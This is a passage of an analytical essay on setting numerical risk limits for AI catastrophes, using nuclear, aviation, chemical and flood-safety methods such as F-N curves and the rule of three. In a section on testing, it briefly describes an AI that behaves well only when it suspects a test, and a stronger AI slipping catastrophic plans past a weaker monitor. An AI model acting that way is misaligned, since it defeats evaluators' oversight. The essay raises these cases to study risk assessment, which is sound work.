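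A limit on individual risk protects the people who live next to a hazardous site. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for consultation, includes the principle that "no individual bears an unacceptable risk of harm". Such a limit doesn't restrict how many people may die in a single event. Systems A, B and C each kill 100 people a year on average, and if that risk is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's chance of death is 1 in 80 million a year. All three systems are well within the "broadly acceptable" category. A machine with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth would be exactly on the boundary of that category, with an average of 8,000 deaths a year.

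The British figures were not written for such a machine, and ONR has a separate target for accidents that could kill 100 or more people.

### Severity beyond the cut-off

A limit on large accidents should distinguish the three systems better, but the margin by which a system passes can mislead. Under the rule of 1 in 1,000 a year for events with 50 or more deaths, System A, which kills 100 people about once a year, fails badly. System B passes with a tenfold margin and System C with a 10,000-fold margin. A regulator who judged safety by this margin would call C the safest, although it is the only one that could kill a billion people.

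The result doesn't depend on how far an event exceeds the cut-off. If B's event killed 10 million people instead of 1 million, B would pass by the same margin. The result also doesn't depend on events below the cut-off, so a system that killed 49 people every day, or nearly 18,000 a year, would pass. A different cut-off would have the same problem. For example, under a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for events with a million or more deaths, B fails and C passes, and A also passes because its accidents are too small to count.

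Regulators deal with this by using several thresholds at once, as in the aviation table. ONR sets similar targets for the radiation dose that a fault may give to people outside a nuclear site. The target dose is 1 millisievert for faults that start more often than once in 1,000 years, 10 for those between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 years, and 100 for rarer ones.

However many severity steps there are, all harms beyond the last one count the same. This matters little in aviation, where the top class is "catastrophic" and an airliner holds a few hundred people, so the worst accident isn't vastly worse than an ordinary crash. The harm from an AI catastrophe is limited only by the size of the human population, so a threshold copied from aviation lacks the low limit on harm that made it work there.

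### Per hour, per query or per developer

The unit of exposure matters as much as the cut-off. An AI company might promise "aviation-level safety", or 1 catastrophe per billion hours of operation. If it counts the whole service as one aircraft that runs day and night, or 8,760 hours a year, the promise allows a probability of catastrophe of about 1 in 114,000 a year. If it instead counts each of a million copies running at the same time as a separate aircraft, the promise allows almost nine catastrophes a year.

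Limits per hour or per query (a single request to the system) let the total risk grow with use. That is reasonable for flying, because extra flight hours benefit the extra passengers on board. It is harder to defend when most of the victims would be people who never used the system. A yearly limit caps the total risk, but a heavily used system then needs a very low probability of failure per query. At a billion queries a day, a yearly limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of failure allows fewer than 3 failures per quadrillion queries.

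A yearly limit must also specify whether it applies to each model, each developer or all developers together. Suppose ten developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe in a given year is then about 1 in 1,000. Every developer could meet a limit of 1 in 10,000 while the public faced ten times that risk. If the limit applied to each model and each developer ran five models, each at the limit, the combined yearly chance would be about 1 in 200.

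If all ten developers used the same flawed component and always failed together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would drop to 1 in 10,000. But that catastrophe would involve ten systems at once and might well be far larger, and a threshold with a low cut-off would not reflect the difference in size.

A sounder method is to set a limit on the total probability and divide it, as the Concorde regulators did. A society that would accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year from the whole industry could allow ten developers 1 in 100,000 each. With five models per developer and three kinds of catastrophe per model, each combination of model and catastrophe would get about 1 in 1.5 million. Koessler and colleagues report that US regulators of rocket launches went in the other direction, replacing separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast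 with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three.

AI has no agreed budget of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers' frameworks judge risks one at a time and often have no stated rule for adding them up. They also point out that in aviation the regulator, not each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Competition makes a shared budget more important. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company may count its rivals' expected systems as part of the baseline, each company can be reckless partly because it expects the others to be.

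The probability of failure can also miss risks if it covers too short a period. A 12-month window suits a company's yearly planning, but developing a biological weapon may take several years, so an attack that began with an AI system's help could occur after the window ends.

### What a clean record proves

Setting a limit is much easier than showing that a system meets it. Suppose testers run a system $n$ times, each trial is independent, and each has the same unknown probability $p$ of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

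$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/$n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a bound of about 3 in 1,000. To support a claim of 1 in a billion, testers need about 3 billion trials without a failure. If each trial is an hour of flight, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have to fly day and night for 342 years. One failure along the way raises the bound to about 4.7/$n$, so testing has to go on for more than half as long again to support the same claim.

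Software engineers met this limit in the early 1990s, when computers began to fly airliners. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the failure rates that such software needs. Engineers could not solve the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among the outputs, because the calculation would then depend on the versions failing independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

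Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), came to a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record lets you expect next. Suppose a program has run for time $t$ without failing, and before the run you considered every failure rate equally plausible. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that it runs for a further time $s$ without failing is

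$$\frac{t}{t+s}$$

If a program has run for a year without failure, and there is no other strong reason to trust it, the chance that it will run for another year without failure is one half. For 99.9 per cent confidence that it will not fail in the next year, it would need to have run for 999 years without failure.

Aircraft engineers get their other reasons from design, by breaking a catastrophe into smaller failures that are common enough to test. If a catastrophe requires two independent failures, with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per flight hour, the chance of both in the same hour is 1 in a billion, and checking each probability takes a few hundred thousand hours of testing or less. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. If one in every 1,000 cases of the first failure comes from a fire that also destroys the second component, the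 joint probability is at least 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA warns that independence "may not exist in the practical sense" and tells manufacturers to look for shared causes such as fires, leaking fluids, bird strikes and maintenance errors. It also accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible for complex systems, and relies on strict control of how engineers write and check the software.

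AI developers also combine several safeguards. They train a model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its answers and monitor its users. Multiplying the failure rates of these layers could understate the chance that they all fail, because a disguised request may get past both the model and the filter for the same reason, especially if the developer built the filter from a similar model.

### Why AI tests differ from real use

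Queries cost less than flight hours, and a popular AI system answers 3 billion of them in a few days, so that many trials may be achievable. But the rule of three applies only if the trials are independent random draws from the conditions in which people will use the system, and tests of AI violate this requirement in several ways.

Tests may leave out some kinds of request entirely. Suppose a model passes 3 billion tests, but one real request in a million is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the model fails on 1 per cent of those. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 in 100 million, ten times the upper bound of 1 in a billion that the tests seemed to establish. Running more tests of the same kind wouldn't reveal these failures.

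Attackers don't choose inputs at random either. The Alignment Research Center's proposal *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* points out that people searching for inputs that cause dangerous behaviour may have more resources than the developer's own testers had. Once somebody finds such an input, others can copy it, so one that would come up by chance once in a trillion queries may be used a thousand times in an afternoon. Similarly, ONR, the British nuclear regulator, keeps numerical risk estimates out of its security decisions because they do not capture the deliberate actions of an "intelligent adversary" well. The nuclear figures that people quote as a model for AI are therefore limits on accidents, and ONR does not apply them to sabotage or theft, the nearest nuclear equivalents of deliberate misuse.

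The system may also behave differently when it is being tested. The Alignment Research Center considers an AI that has harmful aims but behaves well whenever it suspects a test. Its clean record would then be evidence of its skill at recognising tests. Engineers in older industries have not had to deal with this, because a brake does not work better when an inspector is watching.

### Estimating failures that nobody has found

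The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophic response from the inner workings of a model, without first finding an input that causes one. Let $M(x)$ be the model's response to an input $x$, drawn from a distribution $D$, and let $C$ be a detector that returns 1 if the response is catastrophic and 0 if not. The researchers want to know

$$P_{x \sim D}\left[C(M(x)) = 1\right]$$

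when it is so small that billions of samples might contain no catastrophe.

They illustrate the idea with a detector that raises the alarm only when a response is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If researchers can find the model's internal feature behind each of these, and each feature is active on 1 input in 100, they can multiply the probabilities to get an estimate of $(1/100)^{20}$, or $10^{-40}$, without having to observe a catastrophe. As with the aircraft components, the estimate relies on the features being independent. If all 20 always became active together, the true probability would be 1 in 100.

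One method in the proposal estimates the probability of an alarm by working through the model layer by layer. It approximates the numbers in each layer with a bell-shaped distribution, estimates what the next layer does to that distribution, and calculates the probability from the final result. The researchers explain why this can go badly wrong. For example, a network's first layer might compute a complicated yes-or-no answer from the input, and its second layer might compute the same answer again and check that the two match. They always match, but the method does not keep track of how the first answer depends on the input, so it treats the two as separate coin tosses and puts the chance of a match at 50 per cent. The researchers consider the layer-by-layer approach fundamentally flawed for reasons like this and present it mainly to show what a better method would have to do.

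In their early experiments, none of their methods beat importance sampling, in which testers deliberately choose inputs more likely to cause the failure and then correct the estimate for this. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, who both worked on the proposal, later published a fuller comparison, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They tried to predict how often small language models would produce particular rare words. Methods that extrapolated from the models' internal numbers did better than plain random sampling, but importance sampling, which still has to search for failing inputs, did better than either. The models were far smaller than those in commercial use, and a computer could recognise the "failure" with certainty.

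Even rough estimates may be useful for telling an honest model from one that is only pretending to be safe, because this only requires comparing their probabilities of catastrophe. The pretending model would sometimes misjudge whether it was in a test, so its probability should be much higher, even if both are tiny. Checking a model against a failure threshold is harder because it requires the absolute probability. It also requires a working catastrophe detector, which the Alignment Research Center doesn't yet know how to build. The center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI inspect a stronger AI's proposals, but the stronger AI might find a catastrophic plan that the weaker one could never recognise.

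### From one model to society

The probability of a catastrophe depends on more than a model's failure rate, so even a perfect estimate of that rate would not be enough to calculate it. Suppose a model gives usable instructions for a biological weapon in 1 of every 10 billion responses, and it produces a trillion responses a year. That makes 100 sets of instructions a year. If 1 in 1,000 reaches somebody who tries to use them, and 1 attempt in 5,000 succeeds, one successful attack is expected every 50,000 years. Only the first of these four numbers describes the model. The others depend on how many people use it, what they want and how hard the laboratory work is, and any of them could change by a factor of ten without any change to the model.

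The calculation can also miss attacks entirely. An attacker might combine a hundred harmless-looking answers, none of which would set off a detector. For loss of control, the gap between failure and harm may be smaller, because a single action by a capable system could start a disaster. The size of the disaster would still depend on what the system had access to and whether anyone could stop it.

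### Choosing a number for AI

Koessler and colleagues offer an illustrative limit for AI, under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. They leave X and Y unspecified and think regulators have the best claim to set them, because the choice involves valuing lives, weighing benefits against harms and deciding how cautious to be when the estimates are poor. According to Ziosi and colleagues, other researchers want developers to present a structured argument that the probability of catastrophe stays below an acceptable level for as long as a system is in use, which also requires someone to choose that level.

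Limits in other industries differ too widely for copying one to settle what the limit for AI should be. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite British limits on transporting dangerous substances, which treat a probability of 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and 1 in a million as acceptable. The corresponding Swiss figures for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. System C's probability of 1 in 10 million would be acceptable under the British limits but is 100 times the level the Swiss limits treat as unacceptable.

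Shipping regulators tried to derive a limit from benefits. They worked out how much economic value aviation produces for each death it risks, measuring value by company revenue, and applied the ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue may leave out much of the benefit, such as scientific advances. The method would also let a company justify a greater risk to everyone by earning more money, which is hard to accept when the people at risk are not its customers.

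## Societal exceedance curves

A failure threshold limits the probability of harm at one chosen severity, while an exceedance curve covers every severity. In an F-N curve, the exceedance curve for deaths, $F(N)$ is the expected number of events per year that kill $N$ or more people. A regulator who has the curve can check any failure threshold by reading one point on it.

### Building a curve from a list of scenarios

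Suppose that an AI system runs a regional power grid and analysts have found four ways it could kill people. To draw the curve, they sort the scenarios from most to least severe and keep a running total of the frequencies. The numbers here are invented.

| Scenario | Deaths | Events per 100,000 years | Events per 100,000 years with at least this many deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid collapses for months | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |
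| Regional blackout in winter | 1,000 | 50 | 51 |
| City blackout in a heatwave | 50 | 400 | 451 |
| Local blackout | 10 | 1,000 | 1,451 |

The analysts add up the frequencies starting with the most severe event, because an event that kills 20,000 people also counts as one that kills at least 50. Events with 50 or more deaths therefore occur about once every 222 years, although the city blackout alone would occur once every 250 years.

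The curve descends in steps from left to right. Engineers usually draw it on logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, because ordinary axes would squeeze 10 deaths and 1,000 deaths together against the left edge. TU Delft's *Risk Curve* notes that analysts rarely know the true distribution of damage and have to approximate it with a finite set of scenarios like these.

Where accidents are common, curves can be drawn from records instead of scenarios. *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses records of fatal rail, road and air accidents between 1967 and 2001. *Quantifying distribution system resilience from utility data* (2024) uses an electricity company's records to estimate the probability that a power cut costs customers more than a given amount. The researchers multiply this probability by the number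 of power cuts a year to get a yearly frequency. For example, if 1 power cut in 100 is very costly and there are 500 a year, there are on average five very costly power cuts a year.

### The average as an area

The expected harm from the grid system is 20,000 + 50,000 + 20,000 + 10,000 deaths per 100,000 years, or one death a year. The area under the curve gives the same answer. A scenario that kills 50 people raises the curve by its own frequency at every whole number from 1 to 50, so it adds 50 times its frequency to the area. If scenario $i$ has frequency $f_i$ and kills $N_i$ people, then

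$$\sum_{n \geq 1} F(n) = \sum_i f_i N_i$$

For the grid, the curve has a height of 1,451 over the first 10 deaths, 451 over the next 40, 51 over the next 950 and 1 over the last 19,000. These four rectangles have areas of 14,510, 18,040, 48,450 and 19,000, which add up to 100,000. The rule applies to ordinary axes, so readers can't reliably judge the average by eye from a logarithmic graph.

Systems A, B and C each kill 100 people a year on average, and each has a curve with a single step. A's step is 100 deaths wide and 1 event a year high, B's is 1 million deaths wide and 1 in 10,000 a year high, and C's is 1 billion deaths wide and 1 in 10 million a year high. The area under each curve is the average, 100 deaths a year. An analyst can always calculate the average from a curve, but cannot tell from an average of 100 which of the three curves it came from.

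### Single events and yearly totals

Insurers draw two kinds of exceedance curve. One gives the probability that the largest single event in a year causes at least a given loss, and the other gives the probability that all the year's events together cause at least that loss. A reinsurer, which insures other insurers, needs the first curve if its contract pays out for each hurricane. An insurer needs the second to estimate whether it could pay all of a year's claims.

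The difference is large for System A. None of its events kills more than 100 people, so its single-event curve drops to zero above 100 deaths. But if events arrive independently, the year's total reaches 200 deaths in 26 per cent of years and 500 deaths in about one year in 270. For B and C the two curves are practically the same, because two events in one year almost never happen. (B would have such a year about once in 200 million.)

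An F-N curve describes single events, so it depends on what the analyst counts as one event. *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* (Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues, 2010) estimates a curve for each Dutch dike ring, an area enclosed by flood defences and high ground. It adds these curves together to get a national one, which assumes that no two areas flood at the same time. The paper describes this as only a first approximation, since the flood of 1953 caused about 140 breaches in about ten of today's dike rings. If a storm kills 200 people in each of ten areas, an analyst can record ten events with 200 deaths each or one event with 2,000. Both give the same yearly total but different curves. Analysts would have to make the same choice about an attacker who used one software flaw to shut down a thousand hospitals in a week.

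### From Farmer's line to Canvey Island

In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority drew a graph of how often a reactor accident might happen against how much radioactive iodine it would release. He proposed a line on the graph to separate acceptable accidents from unacceptable ones. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 plotted curves for deaths and compared reactors with hazards such as dam failures and air crashes.

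Comparisons like this became a common way to argue that something was safe enough. TU Delft describes the case of a petrochemical storage site on Tokyo Bay, whose tanks stood on soft ground in an earthquake zone. The engineers persuaded the regulator by plotting the site's risk alongside the risks of existing projects around the world. Their argument assumed that society accepts the risks of what it has already built. It also required similar projects with known risks, which developers of advanced AI don't have.

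The British criterion also began with an existing site, Canvey Island on the Thames, where industrial installations were clustered next to people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged the risk to be just tolerable. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) bases its limit on that judgement, treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

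That is a single point, and a regulator has to choose a slope to turn it into a criterion line. On logarithmic axes, a line with slope −1 allows accidents with ten times as many deaths a tenth as often. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which HSE has since withdrawn, assumed this slope for sites covered by British rules on major chemical accidents. It gives the limit

$$F(N) \leq \frac{0.01}{N}$$

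The guidance assumed a second boundary 100 times lower, below which the risk is "broadly acceptable". Between the two, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, as the operator of a nuclear plant must. At 50 deaths, this band runs from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 500,000 a year. The imaginary grid system is above the band, because it has one such event every 222 years, which is about 23 times the upper limit.

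HSE did not treat the line as a strict rule. Its guidance mentions a policy of not enforcing safety improvements when the only reason for them is the risk to society as a whole from large accidents. HSE also says that its criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. AI is even less like a chemical plant than these are, so comparing an AI system with the British line illustrates the method without establishing whether the system is acceptable.

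The Dutch government uses a stricter line, $0.001/N^2$. Jonkman and colleagues report that officials developed it for filling stations selling liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all major hazardous sites. At 50 deaths it allows a frequency of 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times lower than the British limit. According to TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, Dutch authorities must give reasons for accepting a risk even when it falls below the line.

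### What the slope assumes about large accidents

The slope makes little difference for accidents near the British anchor of 50 deaths, but an enormous difference for accidents far from it. The table compares Systems A, B and C with two lines through that anchor.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths per event | 100 | 1 million | 1 billion |
| Frequency per year | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
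| Limit with slope −1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 100 billion |
| Times above the limit | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Limit with slope −2 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 2 trillion | 1 in 2 quintillion |
| Times above the limit | 20,000 | 200 million | 200 billion |

On a line with slope −1, frequency times deaths is constant. For a system with only one kind of event, that product is the expected annual harm, so the three systems, which have the same expected harm, are equally bad by this test. On a line with slope −2, frequency times the *square* of deaths is constant. For independent events of one size, that product is the variance of yearly deaths. Dividing each system's variance by 0.5, the constant for this line, gives the bottom row of the table.

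The slope can also change what an operator repairs first. With a slope of −1, the grid system exceeds the limit most at 1,000 deaths, by a factor of 51, so the operator would start with the winter blackout. With a slope of −2, it exceeds the limit most at 20,000 deaths, by a factor of 8,000, so the operator would start with the collapse of the grid.

TU Delft calls slope −1 "risk neutral" and slope −2 "risk averse", as the steeper line reflects public aversion to losing many people at once. In *F-N Criterion lines*, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj tries to express that aversion in money. He values a single death at 7 million Swiss francs and calculates what each slope implies for larger accidents. An accident that kills 1,000 people counts as a loss of 7 billion francs with slope −1, 7 trillion with slope −2 and 7,000 trillion with slope −3. By his figures, the last amount is more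 than 70 times the world's yearly economic output.

Høj grants that a large accident may do further damage beyond the deaths, but he thinks analysts should estimate that damage directly instead of including it in the slope. This seems right for AI, where the line would have to extend much further than in his examples. With slope −2, System C's billion deaths would count as a loss of 7 × 10²⁴ francs, and nobody choosing a slope for chemical plants had such a number in mind. Choosing a slope also means taking a position on the moral question of whether deaths matter more when they happen together.

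A regulator can also add a cut-off, a number of deaths beyond which no frequency is acceptable. A cut-off at 100 million deaths would rule out System C without affecting A or B. HSE accepts the underlying idea that society regards some consequences as too extreme, however unlikely they are. But analysts can't show that a frequency is exactly zero, so a strict cut-off would ban any activity with a conceivable route to such a disaster.

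### Evans and Verlander's objection

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, argue that criterion lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. If $C(n)$ is the criterion line, a system's result depends on a single number,

$$v = \max_n \frac{F(n)}{C(n)}$$

and the system passes if $v$ is no greater than 1. Only the worst point on the curve matters, and the rest of the curve could be anywhere below the line without changing the verdict.

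Høj gives an example with the line $0.01/N$. A system with one kind of accident, exactly on the line, kills 0.01 people a year on average. A system whose curve touches the line at every whole number up to 1,000 kills 0.075. Both are just tolerable, although one is 7.5 times as deadly. The gap would be wider for AI, since a single event could kill far more than 1,000 people. If the second curve followed the line up to 8 billion deaths, the ratio would be about 23.

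The inconsistency appears when two systems are considered together. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, use a line that allows $1/N$ accidents a year with $N$ or more deaths, and apply it to two plants. One has an accident with 10 deaths every 10 years, and the other has an accident with 100 deaths every 100 years, so each is exactly on its line. If each plant is just tolerable, the pair should also be just tolerable against the sum of the two limits, $2/N$. But the pair has 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is 55 per cent of the combined limit of 0.2, and it comes no closer to the limit at any other value of $N$.

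Assessing the plants together can even reverse the verdict. Suppose both have accidents one and a half times as often. Each is now 50 per cent above its line, so a regulator who looked at them separately would reject both. Together they have 0.165 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths and 0.015 with 100 or more, below the combined limits of 0.2 and 0.02. A regulator who looked at them together would therefore approve both, although the plants and the danger to their neighbours are the same.

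This happens because the plants are worst at different severities, so when they are added together, the room one plant leaves under the limit at a given severity offsets the other's higher risk there. Expected harm doesn't have this problem, because averages add up. Evans and Verlander therefore recommend minimising the expected "disutility" of accidents, or average harm.

A defender of criterion lines could reply that the limits shouldn't be added. If a line is meant to protect one town from frequent disasters, two plants next to that town should share a single limit of $1/N$. The original pair then narrowly fails, with 0.11 accidents a year against a limit of 0.1. That is sensible for neighbouring plants, but the result now depends on how widely the regulator draws the boundary, because any large enough group of plants would fail even if each were tolerable alone.

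Four years after the objection, HSE said that the method was "not without its drawbacks" but helpful "if used sensibly", and described its criteria as guidelines that inspectors should interpret with common sense. This answers the objection only if officials look at the rest of the curve. In the withdrawn guidance, HSE moved closer to Evans and Verlander's position. It said that researchers had questioned the use of explicit aversion to large accidents, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths. It set the upper boundary at 75,000 without giving a unit. The figure makes sense as deaths per million years, because the area under HSE's line up to 1,000 deaths is 0.075 deaths a year.

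Engineers can also keep separate severity classes but test the total risk across them. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025), which deals with industrial safety systems, allows assessors to compare this total with a combined limit. A system that is slightly over the limit for one class can then pass if it is well under the limits for the others.

If regulators used only average deaths, A, B and C would all be equal again, which was the original difficulty. But Evans and Verlander's rule doesn't require disutility to be proportional to deaths. A regulator who thinks large accidents are disproportionately worse could give an accident with $N$ deaths a weight of $N^2$, multiply by its frequency and add up the results. By this measure C would be far more dangerous than A, and regrouping the systems would not change the total. Their objection therefore shows that the line fails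 as a mechanical test, but it gives regulators no reason to stop drawing the curve.

### Splitting one activity into several

In a risk matrix, a common table that classes each scenario by likelihood and severity, an analyst can make a risk look smaller by dividing an alarming scenario into ten narrower ones, each with a tenth of the frequency. TU Delft notes that such matrices generally leave out the cumulative effect of several possible events. An F-N curve prevents this problem by adding frequencies from the most severe outcomes down, so the ten narrower scenarios add up to the original frequency.

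A company can still meet the limit by dividing the *activity* instead. Suppose a chemical site could have an accident that kills 50 people, with a frequency of 1 in 2,500 a year, twice the British limit. If the owner splits it into two sites, each with half the frequency, both are exactly at the limit. To limit this, HSE assesses all the chemical units that one company controls at one location as a single activity. It does the same for a whole cross-country pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods.

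AI has no site boundary to prevent such a division. If System C's owner split the service into 10,000 regional products, each with an equal share of the frequency, every product would be exactly on the British line with slope −1. The combined chance of a billion deaths would still be 1 in 10 million a year. With slope −2, the owner would need 200 billion products to reach the line, so a steeper slope makes it much harder to meet the limit by splitting a service that could cause the largest disasters.

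The remedy is again a total limit that regulators divide, as they did for Concorde. A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed a national limit that includes both the average number of deaths a year, $E(N)$, and the standard deviation, $\sigma(N)$:

$$E(N) + 3\sigma(N) \leq 100\beta$$

Here $\beta$ depends on how voluntary and beneficial the activity is, ranging from 100 for mountain climbing to 0.01 for living near a factory that brings the residents no benefit. Systems A, B and C would score about 400, 30,000 and 949,000, far above the limit of 1 for an involuntary risk with no benefit.

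To divide the national limit among $N_a$ independent sites, Dutch engineers give each site a line of the form $C/N^2$, with

$$C = \left(\frac{100\beta}{3\sqrt{N_a}}\right)^2$$

If the number of sites doubles, $C$ halves, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one site into two. With $\beta = 0.03$ and 1,000 sites, the formula gives $C = 0.001$, the constant in the Dutch line for hazardous sites.

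The formula works only if the sites fail independently. If all 1,000 failed at the same time, the standard deviation of yearly deaths would be about 32 times as large as the formula implies. Simultaneous failure is very unlikely for filling stations in different towns, but much more likely for AI products that share a model.

### What a curve for AI would need

Parts of a societal exceedance curve can already be drawn. Anterola and colleagues' assumptions about cyberattacks, described earlier, give a frequency and an average cost for each of ten pathways. Adding up the frequencies, starting with the most costly pathway, produces an exceedance curve in dollars for the attacks that public access to a highly capable AI model would add.

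| Damage of at least | Added attacks per year |
|---|---|
| $10,000 | 2.36 million |
| $550,000 | 19,500 |
| $4 million | 4,500 |
| $50 million | 1.6 |
| $500 million | 0.35 |
| $3 billion | 0.0026 |
| $10 billion | 0.00024 |

The area under this curve is the $67.9 billion a year that the researchers calculated, but the curve's shape is unreliable. Between $4 million and $50 million, the frequency falls from 4,500 a year to 1.6. The real frequency is very unlikely to fall so sharply. The drop comes from treating every attack in a pathway as if it cost exactly the average, so that no attack on a large company ever costs $20 million. The curve also stops at $10 billion, the average for the most severe pathway, although worse attacks are possible.

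Each scenario needs a range of severities and a frequency for each part of that range. Jonkman and colleagues lacked this information for floods. They had only a flood probability and an average death toll for each dike ring, so they assumed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a given toll falls by the same proportion with each additional death. They found that it fitted the three areas that had detailed studies.

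Assuming an exponential distribution of deaths has a large effect on the estimated probability of the worst outcomes. Their figures for the dike ring of IJsselmonde are a flood every 4,000 years with an average of 1,341 deaths. With an exponential distribution, the probability of a flood with 10,000 or more deaths is about 1 in 7 million a year. With a distribution that has the same average but a tail that eventually falls with the square of the number of deaths, it is about 1 in 286,000, or 24 times higher. Dutch engineers could check the shape against detailed studies of similar floods. Nobody has a detailed curve for even one kind of AI catastrophe, and for biological attacks the frequencies are missing too.

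Analysts would also need to agree on a method. Jonkman and colleagues report that the risk contours around Dutch chemical plants varied by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the engineer's judgement. This caused problems with permits, so the government prescribed a single model with little room for interpretation. As a result, analysts could no longer make full use of what they knew about a particular site. A prescribed model for AI would make different companies' curves comparable, but any kind of disaster it omitted would be missing from all of them.

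Analysts must also state which safeguards a curve assumes. Ziosi and colleagues distinguish inherent risk, before any safeguards, from residual risk, after them. Both can be useful, and comparing their curves would show whether the safeguards reduce the risk of large disasters or only of small ones. Comparing a curve of marginal risk with a line meant for total risk would make the danger look too small.

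Finally, someone would have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger safeguards, instead of limits on the likelihood and severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer a score of 7 per cent for setting its risk tolerance, and recommends that the developer state the most risk it would accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity.

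A line borrowed from another field would be a poor substitute. By Jonkman and colleagues' figures, the flood risk in IJsselmonde is 150,000 times above the Dutch line for a hazardous industrial site, even though they assumed that its flood defences met the legal standards of the time. The industrial line was designed for one installation among many, and a residential area below sea level has a different kind of risk and different benefits. The line would fit an AI system used by a large part of the world's population at least as poorly.

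## Expert forecasts as points on an exceedance curve

Nobody has drawn a full exceedance curve for AI catastrophes, but many people have estimated single points on one. Suppose an expert gives a 3 per cent chance that AI will cause an event with more than a million deaths in the next five years. The severity is a million deaths, and the five-year probability still has to become a yearly one. If $P$ is the probability over $T$ years, the yearly equivalent is

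$$p = 1-(1-P)^{1/T}$$

which here is about 0.6 per cent. The conversion assumes that the risk is the same every year.

One point on the curve limits the rest. An expert who gives a 3 per cent chance to an event with at least a million deaths can't consistently give a higher chance to one with at least 10 million. The point also sets a minimum for expected annual harm. If events with at least a million deaths have a frequency of 0.6 per cent a year, they kill at least 6,000 people a year on average, whatever the rest of the curve looks like.

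### A one in ten chance, 18 times over

The largest set of estimates comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts with the five-level severity scale. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the University of Queensland published it in June 2026. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, with experts from 37 countries. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each result is based on ratings from 34 to 163 people.

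For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, looking ahead to 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale intangible damage, such as the collapse of democracy. The experts' average probability of catastrophic harm, assuming companies and governments add no new safeguards, was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. It was highest for AI with dangerous capabilities (21.5 per cent) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21 per cent).

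The experts also considered a future with "pragmatic", cost-effective safeguards. Five risks stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm (12 per cent each), and inequality and power centralisation (11 per cent each). None of the 24 risks fell below 5 per cent.

The experts did not estimate how the 18 risks overlap, so their forecasts don't determine the chance of at least one catastrophe. If each risk had a probability of exactly 10 per cent, that chance would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but 10 per cent if they all described the same event. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' warning against combining the risks into one figure.

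An expert could expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting anyone to die, so the results should not be read as probabilities of mass death. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, however, reported a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions". The experts gave false or misleading information, for example, a 12.8 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Financial losses alone are enough to meet the definition. At Anterola and colleagues' illustrative estimate of $67.9 billion a year, the cybercrime added by one capable AI model would pass $100 billion in about 18 months. It is unclear whether such a total should count, because the experts judged the harm from a whole category of risk over five years, while an F-N curve describes single events.

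### A tenth of humanity

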